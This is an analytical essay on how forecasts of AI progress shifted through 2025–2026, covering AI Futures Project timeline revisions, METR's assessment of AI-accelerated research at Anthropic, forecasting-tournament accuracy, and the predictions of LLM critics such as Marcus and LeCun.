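Some of these arguments were weaker than they looked at the time. In a February 2026 update, Wiblin reported Epoch AI's reply that the cost of reaching a given level of ability falls by a factor of five to ten each year, so a method that is too expensive today may soon be affordable. The data behind the one-millionth figure was also limited and came from early models. Several researchers told him that reinforcement learning had let models do tasks they had previously failed no matter how much reasoning time they were given.

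### New evidence or a new model?

The AI Futures Project, which wrote *AI 2027*, publishes its reasons whenever it changes its forecasts, so one can see how much of each change came from the world and how much from its own assumptions:

| Update | Main change | Effect on dates |
|---|---|---|
| December 2025 | a new model of AI progress | 1–2 years later |
| April 2026 | new test results and revised assumptions | about 1.5 years earlier |
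| August 2026 | a different main input to the model | slightly earlier |
| November 2026 | METR's assessment of Anthropic | much earlier |

The first change was mostly a correction to the *AI 2027* group's original model, which had missed that improvements get harder to find as researchers use up the easy ones. A company may need a lot of help from AI just to keep progressing at its old speed. According to Wiblin, including this factor moved the group's dates back by one to two years. The correction would have been necessary even if AI had progressed exactly as expected, so the longer timelines alone don't show that progress was disappointing.

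The shift in early 2026 came partly from a faster estimated trend and partly from one forecaster's impression of a new model. In AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026), Daniel Kokotajlo's median for fully automated coding moved from late 2029 to mid-2028, and Eli Lifland's from early 2032 to mid-2030. Fully automated coding here means that an AI company would rather lay off all its human software engineers than stop using AI for software engineering. Kokotajlo now thought that time horizons were doubling every 4 months instead of every 5.5. He also lowered the horizon he thought automated coding would require, at 80 percent reliability, from three years to one, because Opus 4.6 had impressed him.

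A simple calculation suggests how much each revision mattered. The longest 80 percent horizon that April was 1.5 hours, according to the Forecasting Research Institute. Reaching three working years, or about 6,000 hours, requires 12 doublings, or 66 months at the old rate and 48 at the new one. Lowering the requirement to one working year cuts the 48 months to 42. So the shorter doubling time saves about 18 months and the lower requirement about 6. The project's own model gives earlier dates because it allows AI to speed up AI research.

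The lower requirement was a judgement, and the faster doubling time was based only partly on new evidence. New models had continued the fast trend, but METR had also changed its set of tasks, and the forecasters had reexamined the old data. Others saw an even faster trend in the revised data. The forum post *METR Time Horizons* put the doubling time at about 3.5 months, which implies a roughly tenfold increase each year, compared with a little over threefold under METR's original estimate.

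The forecasters also gave some weight to momentum and company claims in their update. Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent, had reached annualised revenue of over $2.5 billion nine months after its release, and some researchers at AI companies kept saying that automated AI research was coming soon. The forecasters did not give the researchers' claims much weight, but it was sensible to give them some. If nobody at the companies had expected automated coding by 2029, that would have been a good reason to doubt it, so it must be evidence for automated coding that some people there did expect it, though perhaps weak evidence.

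In August the project changed its main input from time horizons to how much AI speeds up programmers. Nobody knows what time horizon, if any, would be enough to replace a software engineer. In Kokotajlo's simple version of the new method, AI already made programmers twice as fast, the gain over normal speed doubled every five months, and full automation corresponded to a 20-fold speed-up. The gain then has to grow from 1 to 19 times normal speed, which takes about 21 months. The new method gave nearly the same date as the old one, which made Kokotajlo slightly more confident in it.

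### What METR found at Anthropic

METR's assessment of Anthropic caused the largest change. METR staff spent 11 weeks at the company from August to October 2026, interviewed about 15 employees, and examined internal data on test scores, computing power and staffing. They concluded that Anthropic was improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025.

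The main public evidence of faster progress is Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines scores from many benchmarks. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports that scores had risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, with a 95 percent confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. Other reasonable analyses of the benchmarks gave figures from 1.1 to 2.9. When METR included other developers' models, the figure was 1.4. Either Anthropic's earlier scores had been too low, which would exaggerate the recent rise, or its models are less tuned to benchmarks than its rivals' models are.

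*AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) reports that METR was confident that faster growth in computing power did not explain the acceleration. METR guessed that AI's help with research accounted for about 80 percent of the acceleration, though other factors had probably mattered more in late 2025. The guess matters for forecasts because a speed-up caused by AI can lead to further speed-ups, while one caused by a single good idea may not last.

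Outsiders can't check most of this. METR discloses in its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) that Anthropic redacted more than half of the evidence METR had found most informative, to avoid helping other developers. METR was free to publish its overall conclusions and to say where redactions mattered. It also writes that much of the hidden evidence has several plausible interpretations. Readers therefore have to trust METR, a credible evaluator with unusual access, on how well the hidden evidence supports its conclusions.

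*Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) compares two versions of Anthropic's August risk report, and the public one leaves out uncertainty that the private one includes. In the public version, Anthropic said AI was making research much faster, "but not yet by a factor of 2". In the private version, which METR read, Anthropic put its central estimate just below two, considered that more likely too high than too low, and added that the true figure could plausibly exceed two. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR judged it plausible that Anthropic's models had already crossed the company's early-warning threshold in July.

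How much people changed their forecasts depended on what they had believed beforehand. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, made only minor changes because he had already taken the companies' statements seriously. He was surprised that others, including METR's team, were surprised. Greenblatt had expected AI to speed up progress by a factor of only 1.15 to 1.3 that year. Access to unreleased models also mattered, because the public models alone could be read as showing one jump, at Claude Mythos, with no change in the underlying pace.

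The report was the AI Futures Project's biggest single reason for shortening its timelines. If AI's help accounts for 80 percent of an extra 0.9, it makes progress about 1.7 times as fast. Less than three months earlier, the chance of such a large effect by November was below 4 percent even in Kokotajlo's version of the model. In *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) now all expect a "superhuman AI researcher" in 2027, barring a deliberate slowdown. By this they mean AI that a company would choose over a team of the world's best human researchers without AI. Kokotajlo, the most bullish of them, had previously given even odds of reaching that point before 2029.

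In one method, the group kept only the simulated histories in which AI's effect matched METR's estimate. In the median remaining history, the superhuman researcher arrives in February 2027. But the model's predictions had just been far off, and these histories come from its extreme edge, so they may be extreme in other ways. If the true acceleration is nearer to 1.3, which METR said would not surprise it, the filter keeps the wrong histories. The group also tried simpler extrapolations, which gave dates from mid-2027 to mid-2028. It looked for the model's mistake but came to no strong conclusion, so it was interpreting new evidence with a model it knew was wrong somewhere.

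### Mathematics, Patel and Erdil

Dwarkesh Patel announced on 13 November that he had changed his mind, for a different main reason. Earlier in the year, he would have said that superintelligence, AI far beyond human ability, was at least most of a decade away. By November, he expected AI to match the best human AI researchers within a couple of years. A major reason was how quickly AI had advanced in mathematics, including OpenAI's solution to the Navier–Stokes problem in September. The Riemann proof came a week after his announcement, so it can't have caused his change of mind or the AI Futures Project's.

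In late 2025 Patel had complained that models were getting more impressive as fast as people with short timelines predicted, but more useful only as fast as people with long timelines predicted. The mathematical results were impressive, but they are evidence of usefulness only if the same methods work in other fields. Patel thinks they will work in AI research.

A week later, METR published *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), which added much longer and more open-ended tasks to its tests. Models continued to improve exponentially on some tasks but did worse where success depended on judgement, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). In one test, models designed new AI evaluations, and METR's researchers scored them and considered none useful. Designing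 evaluations is part of AI research, so this result counts against Patel's view that AI research is checkable enough. AI could still speed up research greatly by doing the measurable parts and leaving the rest to people.

AI models can often complete much longer tasks when the work is easy to check. In Redwood Research's *AIs can now often do massive easy-to-verify SWE tasks*, Greenblatt estimated that time horizons were about 20 times longer on easy-to-check software tasks than on METR's tasks. He had expected them to be about 4 times longer. On randomly chosen tasks inside AI companies, horizons were a third to half as long as on METR's. So a model with a 12-hour horizon on METR's tasks might manage 240 hours of human work on some projects and only four to six hours on others.

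*The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) argues that the gap is much wider. Using data that OpenAI and Google published about their own work, Naam finds that, at 80 percent success, the time horizons inferred from the models' benchmark scores are 33 times longer than OpenAI's internal horizon and 41 times longer than Google's. He infers those horizons from an index of other benchmarks instead of measuring them on METR's tasks, so his comparison is mainly a criticism of extrapolation. For *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, Hong (2026) tested six models on real tasks from Epoch AI, and none met the organisation's standard for an employee.

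In his debate with Kokotajlo on 27 November 2026, after the Riemann proof and METR's report, Ege Erdil still expected a longer wait, with a median of 2040 for full automation. But he may have become less sceptical too. In April 2025 he appeared in an episode of Patel's podcast called *AGI is still 30 years away*, which would mean about 2055, though the title may simplify what he thought.

### Why LEAP's experts seemed calmer

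LEAP's experts, by contrast, had raised their average forecast of AI's impact by only 0.20 points in nine months, though the share whose most likely outcome was a "technology of the century" rose from 38 to 53 percent. Among all the experts and superforecasters who answered both times, 15 percent raised their forecast by more than a point and 11 percent lowered it by more than a point, so these changes partly cancelled out.

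LEAP's first survey ran from June to August 2025, and its second from April to May 2026. An expert who became pessimistic after GPT-5 and recovered after Opus 4.6 would have given the same answer both times, so LEAP could have missed the swing entirely. It also ended before the events of that autumn.

The question was also different. LEAP's scale measures AI's effect on society by 2040, so a panelist who moved their AGI forecast from 2033 to 2030 might have no reason to change their answer. The small change is good evidence that most panelists did not radically revise their view of AI's importance, but it does not show that their AGI timelines stayed stable.

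### Was progress steadier than the mood?

Wiblin thinks AI progress was fairly steady. In January 2026 he wrote that AI had "neither gone to the moon nor has it hit a wall", but had become a bit more useful every month. His main evidence was the Epoch Capabilities Index, on which the best models had improved about twice as fast since April 2024 as before. GPT-5 was in the middle of that faster trend. This is strong evidence that progress didn't stop in 2025, but progress that doubles in speed is not very steady. Wiblin suggested, though, that the long-term trend might be a straight line, since there was little data from 2022 and 2023.

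Epoch AI's *Have AI capabilities accelerated* tested whether AI progress had sped up by fitting different curves to part of the data and checking how well each predicted the rest. Three of four measures showed strong evidence of acceleration, which was apparently due to reasoning models. People who became more optimistic in early 2025 were therefore responding to a real change in the pace of progress. METR's assessment suggests a second acceleration from late 2025, at least at Anthropic.

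Progress did not reverse when the mood did, though, and Wiblin offers a plausible reason why mood can change faster than progress. Many people start using a tool only once it is good enough to be worth the trouble, so steady improvement can produce a sudden burst of adoption. Programmers who tried Claude Code over the winter holidays of 2025 may have experienced it as a leap even if it was only slightly better than its predecessor. In late February 2026, Coast FM's *AI is developing so fast it is becoming hard to measure* (2026) described the reaction to METR's graph as having gone "from feverish to panicked".

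Wiblin thought in February that this swing was probably overshooting, like the one before it. But AI progress was already outpacing forecasts that had looked bold that winter. On 14 January, Cotra predicted that the longest time horizon would reach 24 hours by the end of the year. Within weeks, Opus 4.6 was estimated at half that, and by early March she considered her forecast much too conservative (Cotra 2026, *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*).

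Sales seemed to be accelerating too. *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?* (Todd, 2026) reports that the revenue of leading AI companies grew 3.2-fold in 2024, 4.7-fold in 2025 and at an annualised rate of 8-fold in early 2026. Part of this acceleration came from Anthropic, which had been growing faster than OpenAI all along and now made up more of the total. The overall growth rate could therefore rise even if neither company's growth sped up.

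There may be no final answer to whether progress was steady. Lewis (2026) argues in *General capability* that claims about the speed of AI progress need a scale with equal steps of improvement, like degrees for temperature, and that nobody has one. A time horizon that doubles every four months is a straight line on a logarithmic graph but a steep curve on an ordinary one. This objection is weaker against METR's comparison of one index before and after October 2025, but that comparison still assumes that a point near the top of the index represents as much improvement as a point lower down.

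### What happened to beliefs about the route?

During the gloomy months of 2025, Patel interviewed three researchers who described serious limits of LLMs. In September Richard Sutton, a founder of reinforcement learning, called LLMs a dead end because they imitate what people write and do not learn from the consequences of their own actions. In October Andrej Karpathy, a co-founder of OpenAI, said that useful AI agents would take about a decade to get right, partly because they could not keep learning on the job. In November Ilya Sutskever, who helped build the network that won ImageNet in 2012, argued that the age of scaling was giving way to an age of research because models still generalised much worse than people.

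Only Sutton was rejecting the LLM paradigm, although people often grouped these remarks together as evidence that LLMs had failed. Karpathy wanted to add abilities to LLMs, and Sutskever was calling for new ideas about how models learn, which could still lead to a large neural network. In January 2026 Karpathy reported that within weeks he had gone from writing most of his code himself to leaving about 80 percent of it to agents. He had clearly changed his mind about how useful LLMs were for programming, but that is compatible with thinking they still need continual learning to become AGI.

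Sceptics of LLMs also shortened their timelines. Wiblin cites the policy researcher Helen Toner's observation that Marcus and LeCun once thought AI that could replace a human worker was decades away and now put it at around ten years. Both still expect it to come from an approach other than LLMs.

Beliefs about the route to AGI changed most clearly on how far existing methods could go without a breakthrough. After GPT-5's release, Greenblatt thought that if AI fully automated AI research before 2028, the most likely cause would be a large breakthrough rather than steady progress with known methods. In November 2026, Lifland and colleagues found that extending recent trends led to a superhuman AI researcher by the end of 2027, with no new paradigm.

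Wiblin noted in January that any skill Claude had gained at working independently came from Anthropic training it directly on such tasks. People had hoped in early 2025 that skill at mathematics would spread to these tasks by itself, but it had not. An LLM that needs separate training for each kind of work could still automate a great deal, including much of AI research. But its progress would depend on people finding ways to train it on work with no clear right answer, and models were still weakest at such work in METR's November tests.

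## Have forecasters overestimated or underestimated AI progress?

If hype inflates experts' beliefs about AI, their forecasts should overestimate progress. We can't yet check a forecast that AGI will arrive in 2030, but the dates of many narrower predictions have passed. Most of those about test scores underestimated progress, while several famous ones about what AI would do in the world greatly overestimated it.

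### Test scores before ChatGPT

In 2021 Jacob Steinhardt, a machine learning researcher at Berkeley, commissioned forecasts for four benchmarks. One was MMLU, a collection of multiple-choice exams from school to professional level. The best model then scored 44 percent, and the forecasters expected 57.1 percent a year later. The result was 67.5 percent, according to *The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025). The forecasters also badly underestimated progress on MATH, a set of contest problems. *AI forecasting two years in* reports that they had thought scores as high as the actual ones very unlikely. Only one benchmark, which tests whether image classifiers can withstand pictures altered to fool them, improved more slowly than they expected.

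Steinhardt then made his own forecasts for 2023 and did much better. The MATH result fell at the 41st percentile of his predictions and the MMLU result at the 66th, both fairly close to the middle.

The Forecasting Research Institute collected a larger set of forecasts in 2022. Its Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament brought together 169 domain experts and superforecasters, who answered 172 questions about AI, climate change, nuclear war and pandemics and tried to change each other's minds. By September 2025 the institute could score 38 of the questions. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* gives the probabilities that participants had assigned to what AI went on to achieve:

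| Result | Experts | Superforecasters |
|---|---|---|
| Score on MATH | 21.4% | 9.3% |
| Score on MMLU | 25% | 7.2% |
| Score on QuALITY (questions about long texts) | 43.5% | 20.1% |
| Gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad, July 2025 | 8.6% | 2.3% |
| Average | 24.6% | 9.7% |

For the three benchmarks, these figures are best read as chances of scoring at least that high, so a forecaster whose median was exactly right would have given 50 percent. Both groups were too pessimistic, and superforecasters were much more so.

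*The AI Risk Spectrum* concludes that experts underestimate AI even more than forecasters do. The tournament results suggest that experts underestimate it less, and the evidence from 2021 is mostly Steinhardt's impression of what he and his colleagues had expected.

The participants overestimated progress in climate technology, so they were not pessimistic about technology in general. Superforecasters expected hydrogen made with renewable electricity to cost $4.50 per kilogram in 2024 and experts expected $3.50, but it cost $7.50. Both groups also expected machines to remove at least 30 times as much carbon dioxide from the air as the machines actually did. Experts predicted faster progress than superforecasters in both AI and climate technology, which made them more accurate about AI and less accurate about climate technology.

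Better LLMs produced all four AI results, so the results are weaker evidence than four independent surprises would be. Anyone who failed to foresee GPT-4 was likely to be wrong on several questions. The tournament also ended shortly before the release of ChatGPT, so the participants had heard much less hype than forecasters today. Their answers show that experts can be too pessimistic about AI, but they don't show how experts respond to hype.

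Some sets of forecasts were too low, but Open Philanthropy, a large funder of AI safety research, found no evidence of bias in either direction when it pooled the questions from an AI tournament on Metaculus. Those forecasts only narrowly beat chance, however, so they were often wrong.

### People who expected AGI soon

A better test of hype would use people who had heard a lot of it and mostly believed that AI would transform the world. AI Digest surveyed such people around the turn of 2025, when excitement about OpenAI's o3 was at its height. It recruited most of the 421 participants through X and its own newsletter. Most had worked in or studied AI, but usually for five years or less. Half expected that by 2030 machines would be able to do every task better and more cheaply than human workers, and 90 percent expected this by 2040.

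These are the median forecasts for the end of 2025 and the results, from an analysis by Epoch AI:

| Measure | At the start | Forecast | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| RE-Bench (machine learning research problems; 1 = human expert baseline) | 0.60 | 1.1 | 1.13 |
| SWE-bench Verified (repairing real software) | 55% | 88% | 80.9% |
| Cybench (hacking contests) | 35% | 62% | 82% |
| OSWorld (simple computer tasks) | 24.5% | 60% | 72.6% |
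| FrontierMath | 2% | 40% | 40.7% |
| Yearly revenue rate of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI | $4.7 billion | $16 billion | $30.4 billion |
| Americans who name technology as the country's most important problem | about 0.4% | 2% | 0.625% |

The participants were about right on the benchmarks overall, although they expected large improvements on all five. Their biggest error was on revenue, where even these enthusiasts expected only about half the true figure. The outdated starting figure explains only part of that error. The companies' annualized revenue was about $6.4 billion by the end of 2024, and many respondents expected revenue to double or triple, which would have given at most $19.2 billion.

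Participants could also give a range that they were 80 percent sure would contain the answer. For SWE-bench Verified, 87 percent of these ranges contained it, but for revenue only 57.7 percent did. So the revenue forecasts were overconfident as well as too low.

The forecasters overestimated public concern about AI, perhaps because they expected other people to become as worried as they were. Three-quarters of them thought human-level AI had more than a 10 percent chance of leading to something as bad as human extinction.

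The FrontierMath forecasts come closest to showing how a company announcement affects predictions. Before OpenAI announced that o3 had scored about 25 percent, the median forecast was about 30 percent below the eventual result. Afterwards it was about 10 percent above, so the announcement made forecasters slightly too optimistic but more accurate. The 25 percent figure may explain part of the overshoot. It was OpenAI's own measurement, and o3 scored no higher than about 18.7 percent in Epoch's tests.

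Some of the most bullish forecasters overestimated progress on the tests most relevant to automating AI research. According to the AI Futures Project's *Forecast how AI will progress in 2026*, Daniel Kokotajlo and a colleague did well in the survey overall but worst on RE-Bench, where they expected faster progress than occurred.

### Forecasts for 2026

LEAP's panelists were too cautious again. In late 2025 they forecast the best score AI would achieve on LiveCodeBench Pro (Hard), a set of very difficult programming problems. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research* reports that the median expert expected 14 percent in 2026 and 33 percent by the end of 2030. GPT-5.2 reached 33 percent soon after the survey closed.

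That looks like an error of nearly five years, but a difference of two or three problems is enough to turn a good forecast into a terrible one. A reader commented that the set contained only 15 problems and that GPT-5.2 had solved five. The four best earlier models had each solved one, and together they had solved three.

In spring 2026, the median forecasts of all three groups in LEAP's survey put METR's time horizon at 80 percent success between 3 and 3.5 hours by the end of the year. Anthropic's Mythos was already in that range before the survey closed. The experts' median of 3.4 hours, up from 1.5 hours in April, implies a doubling about every seven months, which was METR's original estimate of the long-run trend. Horizons had more recently been doubling every four months, which would have given about 6.3 hours by the end of the year.

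It is not yet clear how far off these forecasts will be. *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026) reports that by November GPT-6 Astra could finish tasks that take a person about a work week, but does not give the success rate. If this is METR's usual 50 percent horizon, and success falls with task length as it did for GPT-5, the 80 percent horizon would be about seven hours, twice what LEAP expected. METR had changed its tasks by then and mostly estimated how long people would need for them, so this is only a rough guess.

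Forecasters can also overcorrect. Cotra first forecast a 24-hour horizon at 50 percent success for the end of 2026, with only a 20 percent chance of more than 40 hours. In March she raised her forecast to over 100 hours. A work week is about 40 hours, so the November result is well above her first forecast and well below her second.

Forecasters may have underestimated AI progress because it sped up, rather than because they were too sceptical. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025) puts scores from many tests on a single scale and extends the trend without relying on anyone's opinion. That method would also have underestimated the previous year's progress, and by more when it included data from before 2023. A forecaster who assumed that AI would keep improving at its old rate would have made the same error.

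The data behind such trends are also limited. *Frontier AI Forecasting Has a Measurement Problem* (2026) began as an attempt to forecast when AI would reach certain milestones, but instead found that many results came from a few sources, that testing methods had changed, and that new versions of a benchmark did not always keep the same scale. Forecasts that appear to confirm each other may therefore depend on the same measurements.

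### Agents, cars and human-level AI

Forecasts of what AI would do outside tests have a worse record. In January 2025 Sam Altman wrote that the first AI agents might "join the workforce" that year and materially change what companies produce. OpenAI's product chief said ChatGPT would start doing things in the real world, such as filling in paperwork and booking hotels. The computer scientist Cal Newport judges in *Why Didn't AI "Join the Workforce" in 2025?* that none of this happened. Agents had become good at programming but not comparably good at other work. In one of his examples, ChatGPT Agent spent 14 minutes failing to choose an option from a menu on a property website.

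Yet in the same year, AI beat the median forecast on OSWorld, which tests this kind of skill. One reason for the mismatch is that a long job can fail at any step. An agent that gets each step right 95 percent of the time, with no chance to correct mistakes, will complete a 20-step job only 36 percent of the time (0.95²⁰ ≈ 0.36). At 99 percent per step, the figure is 82 percent. A score can therefore rise quickly while the product remains too unreliable to use, and a small improvement can then make it useful. Altman's prediction was wrong about 2025, but it looks less foolish after 2026, when agents took over most of the coding at leading AI companies.

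Driving demands much greater reliability, since a single mistake can kill someone. In 2016 Ford promised large numbers of taxis with no steering wheel by 2021, and Elon Musk said that a Tesla would drive itself from Los Angeles to New York by the end of 2017. Neither happened on time, and Ford closed its self-driving venture, Argo AI, in 2022. Waymo, Google's sister company, opened a driverless taxi service to the public in Phoenix in 2020. By spring 2025 it was selling more than 250,000 rides a week, though only in a few American cities. Newport points to its slow and costly mapping of each new city. Those who predicted driverless cars were right that the technology would work, but they greatly underestimated how long it would take to make the cars safe and put them on the roads.

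Predictions of human-level AI have been failing for even longer. In 1965 Herbert Simon wrote that within 20 years machines would be able to do any work a man can do. In *How We're Predicting AI* (2012), Stuart Armstrong and Kaj Sotala examined 95 predictions of when human-level AI would arrive, going back to 1950. More than a third put its arrival 15 to 25 years after the prediction was made. If people say "about 20 years" in 1960 and again in 2000, the number probably depends more on what sounds reasonable than on what they know about AI.

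Armstrong and Sotala also reported that experts' predictions were indistinguishable from those of non-experts. AI Impacts later traced that finding to a spreadsheet error, and both men agreed, so their paper is not evidence that experts predict no better than non-experts. Their sample consists largely of statements that people chose to make in public, which over-represents bold predictions. Simon's optimism was common but not the consensus, since the answers to Donald Michie's poll in the early 1970s were split fairly evenly between 20 years, 50 years and more than 50 years.

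More recent surveys suggest that researchers have underestimated progress. Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues (2026), in *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis*, note that the median date for machines that can do every task moved 13 years earlier between two surveys of AI researchers held a year apart, and the date for the full automation of labour moved 48 years earlier. Researchers would have had little reason to change their answers so much if they had expected that year's progress. They evidently thought their field had been too pessimistic, though only the arrival of AGI can show whether they were right.

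Forecasts were most often too high when they assumed that AI would soon work unsupervised. Replacing a driver or an employee requires a system that rarely fails when nobody is watching, but a company can earn a lot by selling tools that help people, even if the tools make many mistakes. Whether a forecast was about a test or the economy does not fully explain the direction of its error, because people also underestimated AI revenue, which is an economic measure.

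### Can a score support a belief about paradigms?

In all these questions, forecasters predicted how well AI would do, but not what kind of AI would do it. In 2022, someone might have given AI a good chance of winning gold at the Mathematical Olympiad because she expected programs that write formal proofs to get there. Her guess was sensible, since a DeepMind system that wrote its proofs in Lean reached silver-medal standard in 2024. But a year later, LLMs from OpenAI and Google reached gold with proofs in ordinary language. On the tournament question, she would have scored as well as someone who gave the same odds because he expected LLMs to win.

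A wrong forecast can be just as uninformative about paradigms. Some participants in the AI Digest survey gave low forecasts for OSWorld because they thought it required skill with images, which LLMs tend to lack. Their forecasts were too low, but Epoch AI points out that a model can do much of the test without using the graphical display, so the high scores don't show that LLMs had become good with images.

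Views about when AGI will come have little connection with how accurately people forecast benchmark scores. In the AI Digest survey, people who expected human-level AI by 2030 and people who expected it later did about equally well. Those who expected it later scored slightly better, but chance could easily explain the difference. Some forecasters expect the same benchmark scores but disagree about what they mean. Epoch AI gives the example of Eli Lifland and Ege Erdil, who differ mainly on how closely benchmarks track progress towards human-level AI.

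The survey's forecasters were about right on benchmarks, but the AI Futures Project notes that it would be naive to conclude from this that human-level AI is on track for 2030, the forecasters' median date. The two groups scored equally, so the same reasoning would support the later dates just as well. Similarly, in the Forecasting Research Institute's tournament, accuracy on short-term questions had almost no correlation with views about long-term risks.

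People can also be wrong about the date but roughly right about the method, and a score based only on dates gives them no credit for the method. In 1958 Simon and Allen Newell predicted that a computer would be world chess champion within ten years. It took until 1997, but Deep Blue won by searching through possible moves and judging positions by rules that people had largely written. That approach came out of the symbolic tradition that Simon and Newell had helped to found.

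Sarma and colleagues complain that AGI forecasting lacks resolved forecasts to check methods against. Beliefs about which paradigm will reach AGI are even harder to check, because nobody can settle the question until someone builds AGI. Forecasters could start with questions that can be settled sooner, such as whether an LLM will still have the top score on the Remote Labor Index in 2029, or whether a world model will beat LLMs at controlling household robots. They would have to agree beforehand on what counts as an LLM, since the best systems may well combine several approaches.

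## What did critics of large language models predict, and what happened?

Some critics of LLMs have made predictions about the paradigm itself, typically that LLMs will fail at certain tasks because they lack some ingredient of intelligence. People can test these predictions long before anyone builds AGI. Gary Marcus, Yann LeCun and Richard Sutton have made the best-known objections, but they disagree about what LLMs lack.

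### Marcus on going beyond the training data

In 1997, Marcus trained small neural networks to copy binary numbers, with one unit for each digit, as he recounts in *Deep Learning* (2018). He used only even numbers for training. The networks then correctly copied some even numbers they had not seen but failed on every odd number, turning 15 (1111 in binary) into 14 (1110), for example. Even numbers always end in 0 in binary, so the networks had learned to leave the last output unit off.

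The examples fit two rules equally well. One is to copy the number, and the other is to copy every digit except the last and make that one 0. A person who saw the same examples would guess the first. Marcus concluded that neural networks can fill in gaps between their examples but can't go beyond the region the examples cover. He thought this explained many of deep learning's other faults, such as its need for huge amounts of data. He proposed combining deep learning with symbolic AI, in which a rule like *f* = *ma* works for any values.

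This argument leads to clear predictions about a network trained on even numbers, but not about an LLM trained on much of the internet, because what lies outside the LLM's training data is hard to determine. If the LLM solves a new problem, a critic can suppose that it had seen something similar.

Later models overcame some of the limits Marcus described. He wrote that deep learning had no mechanism for learning an abstraction from a verbal definition, such as "schmister" for a sister aged between 10 and 21. Two years later, GPT-3 could use made-up words after reading a definition. He also wrote that deep learning had little to offer on common-sense questions, such as whether sticking a pin into a carrot makes a hole in the carrot or in the pin. Current chatbots can answer that. Marcus was describing the limits of deep learning "thus far", so these weren't strictly predictions, but he presented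 them as signs that AGI would need other tools as well.

In *Math is hard*, Marcus (2023) discussed a model trained on 50 million arithmetic records and objected that 70 percent accuracy is no good for multiplication. That was a fair criticism, and a model could meet it by scoring higher. But his subtitle adds that LLMs don't "truly understand" multiplication however much data they get, and no test score could refute that. The same is true of the phrase "stochastic parrots", a dismissive name coined for LLMs in 2021, which Aaronson used ironically in his headline about the Riemann proof.

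The Tower of Hanoi is a better test, because researchers can make it harder without changing the rules. The player moves a stack of *n* disks to another peg, one at a time, and never puts a larger disk on a smaller one. This takes at least 2ⁿ − 1 moves, which is 7 for three disks and 1,023 for ten. In 2025 Apple researchers found that LLMs could solve small versions but failed on larger ones. Marcus's *Even more good news for the future of neurosymbolic AI* describes a 2026 Tufts University study that tested LLM-like models for controlling robots. With three blocks, the best of these models succeeded 34 percent of the time, while a hybrid with a symbolic planner succeeded 95 percent of the time. With four blocks, which were new to the hybrid, it succeeded 78 percent of the time, and the other models never finished.

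Marcus acknowledges that the Tufts team built its hybrid for this purpose. The study is good evidence that a planner helps with a puzzle whose rules the designers already know, but AGI would have to handle problems its designers didn't foresee. An LLM with access to a computer can also write a short program that solves the puzzle for any number of disks.

Marcus has also made many dated predictions:

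| When | Prediction | Position in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Start of 2025 | no AGI in 2025 | held |
| Start of 2025 | AI agents unreliable in 2025, except perhaps in very narrow uses | mostly held, though agents became good at programming |
| End of 2025 | no AGI in 2026 or 2027 | held so far |
| End of 2025 | home robots "all demo and very little product" in 2026 | apparently held |
| End of 2025 | AI an issue in the American midterm elections | held |
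| End of 2025 | 2025 will be known as the year of the "peak bubble" | doubtful, since technology shares were still near a peak in autumn 2026 |

In *Six or seven predictions for AI 2026*, Marcus counts 16 of his 17 high-confidence predictions for 2025 as correct. Many of them were predictions that little would change, such as that LLMs would keep making things up, that copyright lawsuits would continue, and that AI would replace less than 10 percent of the workforce. Some of these were useful corrections to what Musk and others were promising, but they are weak evidence about whether LLMs can reach AGI. In *Review of past predictions*, Marcus admits that he was "flat out wrong" about investors. He had doubted that OpenAI would get another big funding round.

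Other predictions have no deadline, so they could come true within a year or decades later. Marcus (2026) predicted in June that some form of AI, "probably neurosymbolic", would be far more economical than LLMs and make a fortune.

### The bet with Brundage

Marcus's most useful prediction is a bet he made in December 2024 with Miles Brundage, a policy researcher who had recently left OpenAI. They listed ten tasks and agreed that AI doing eight of them would be strong evidence of generality. If judges decide that AI can do eight by the end of 2027, Marcus gives $2,000 to a charity that Brundage chooses. Otherwise, Brundage gives $20,000 to a charity that Marcus chooses. At those odds, Brundage should accept only if he thinks his chance of winning is at least 10 in 11, or about 91 percent. In January 2025, forecasters on the Metaculus question *Who will win the bet between Gary Marcus and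 Miles Brundage* gave Brundage a 17 percent chance of winning.

His chances now look much better than that. One task is to turn mathematical proofs into a form a computer can check, and Genewein and colleagues cite a batch of hundreds of AI-written mathematical manuscripts, many formalised in Lean. Another is to master new video games within hours, which GPT-6 Astra has done with ARC's small games. A third is to make paradigm-shifting, Nobel-calibre discoveries with little or no human involvement. The Navier–Stokes solution might count, though people disagree about how much it owed to human ideas.

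But the list also includes writing Pulitzer-calibre books and Oscar-calibre screenplays. If AI fails at both, it must do all eight other tasks for Brundage to win, including writing 10,000 lines of bug-free code and legal briefs with no invented cases.

The bet also won't settle which paradigm is right, because any AI system can qualify. If a system that combines an LLM with symbolic tools does eight of the tasks, Marcus will lose the bet but will probably describe the system as neurosymbolic.

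### LeCun on predicting words and predicting the world

LeCun explains his objection most fully in *Learning Abstractions* (LeCun and Manyika, 2026). An LLM gives a probability to every possible next token (a word or piece of a word), which works because there are only about 100,000 tokens. He argues that the same method fails for video because there are far too many possible next frames. Even a grey picture of 100 by 100 pixels, with 256 shades, has 256¹⁰⁰⁰⁰ possible versions, a number with more than 24,000 digits. Most differences between possible frames, such as the exact position of every leaf on a tree, are also impossible to predict and not worth predicting.

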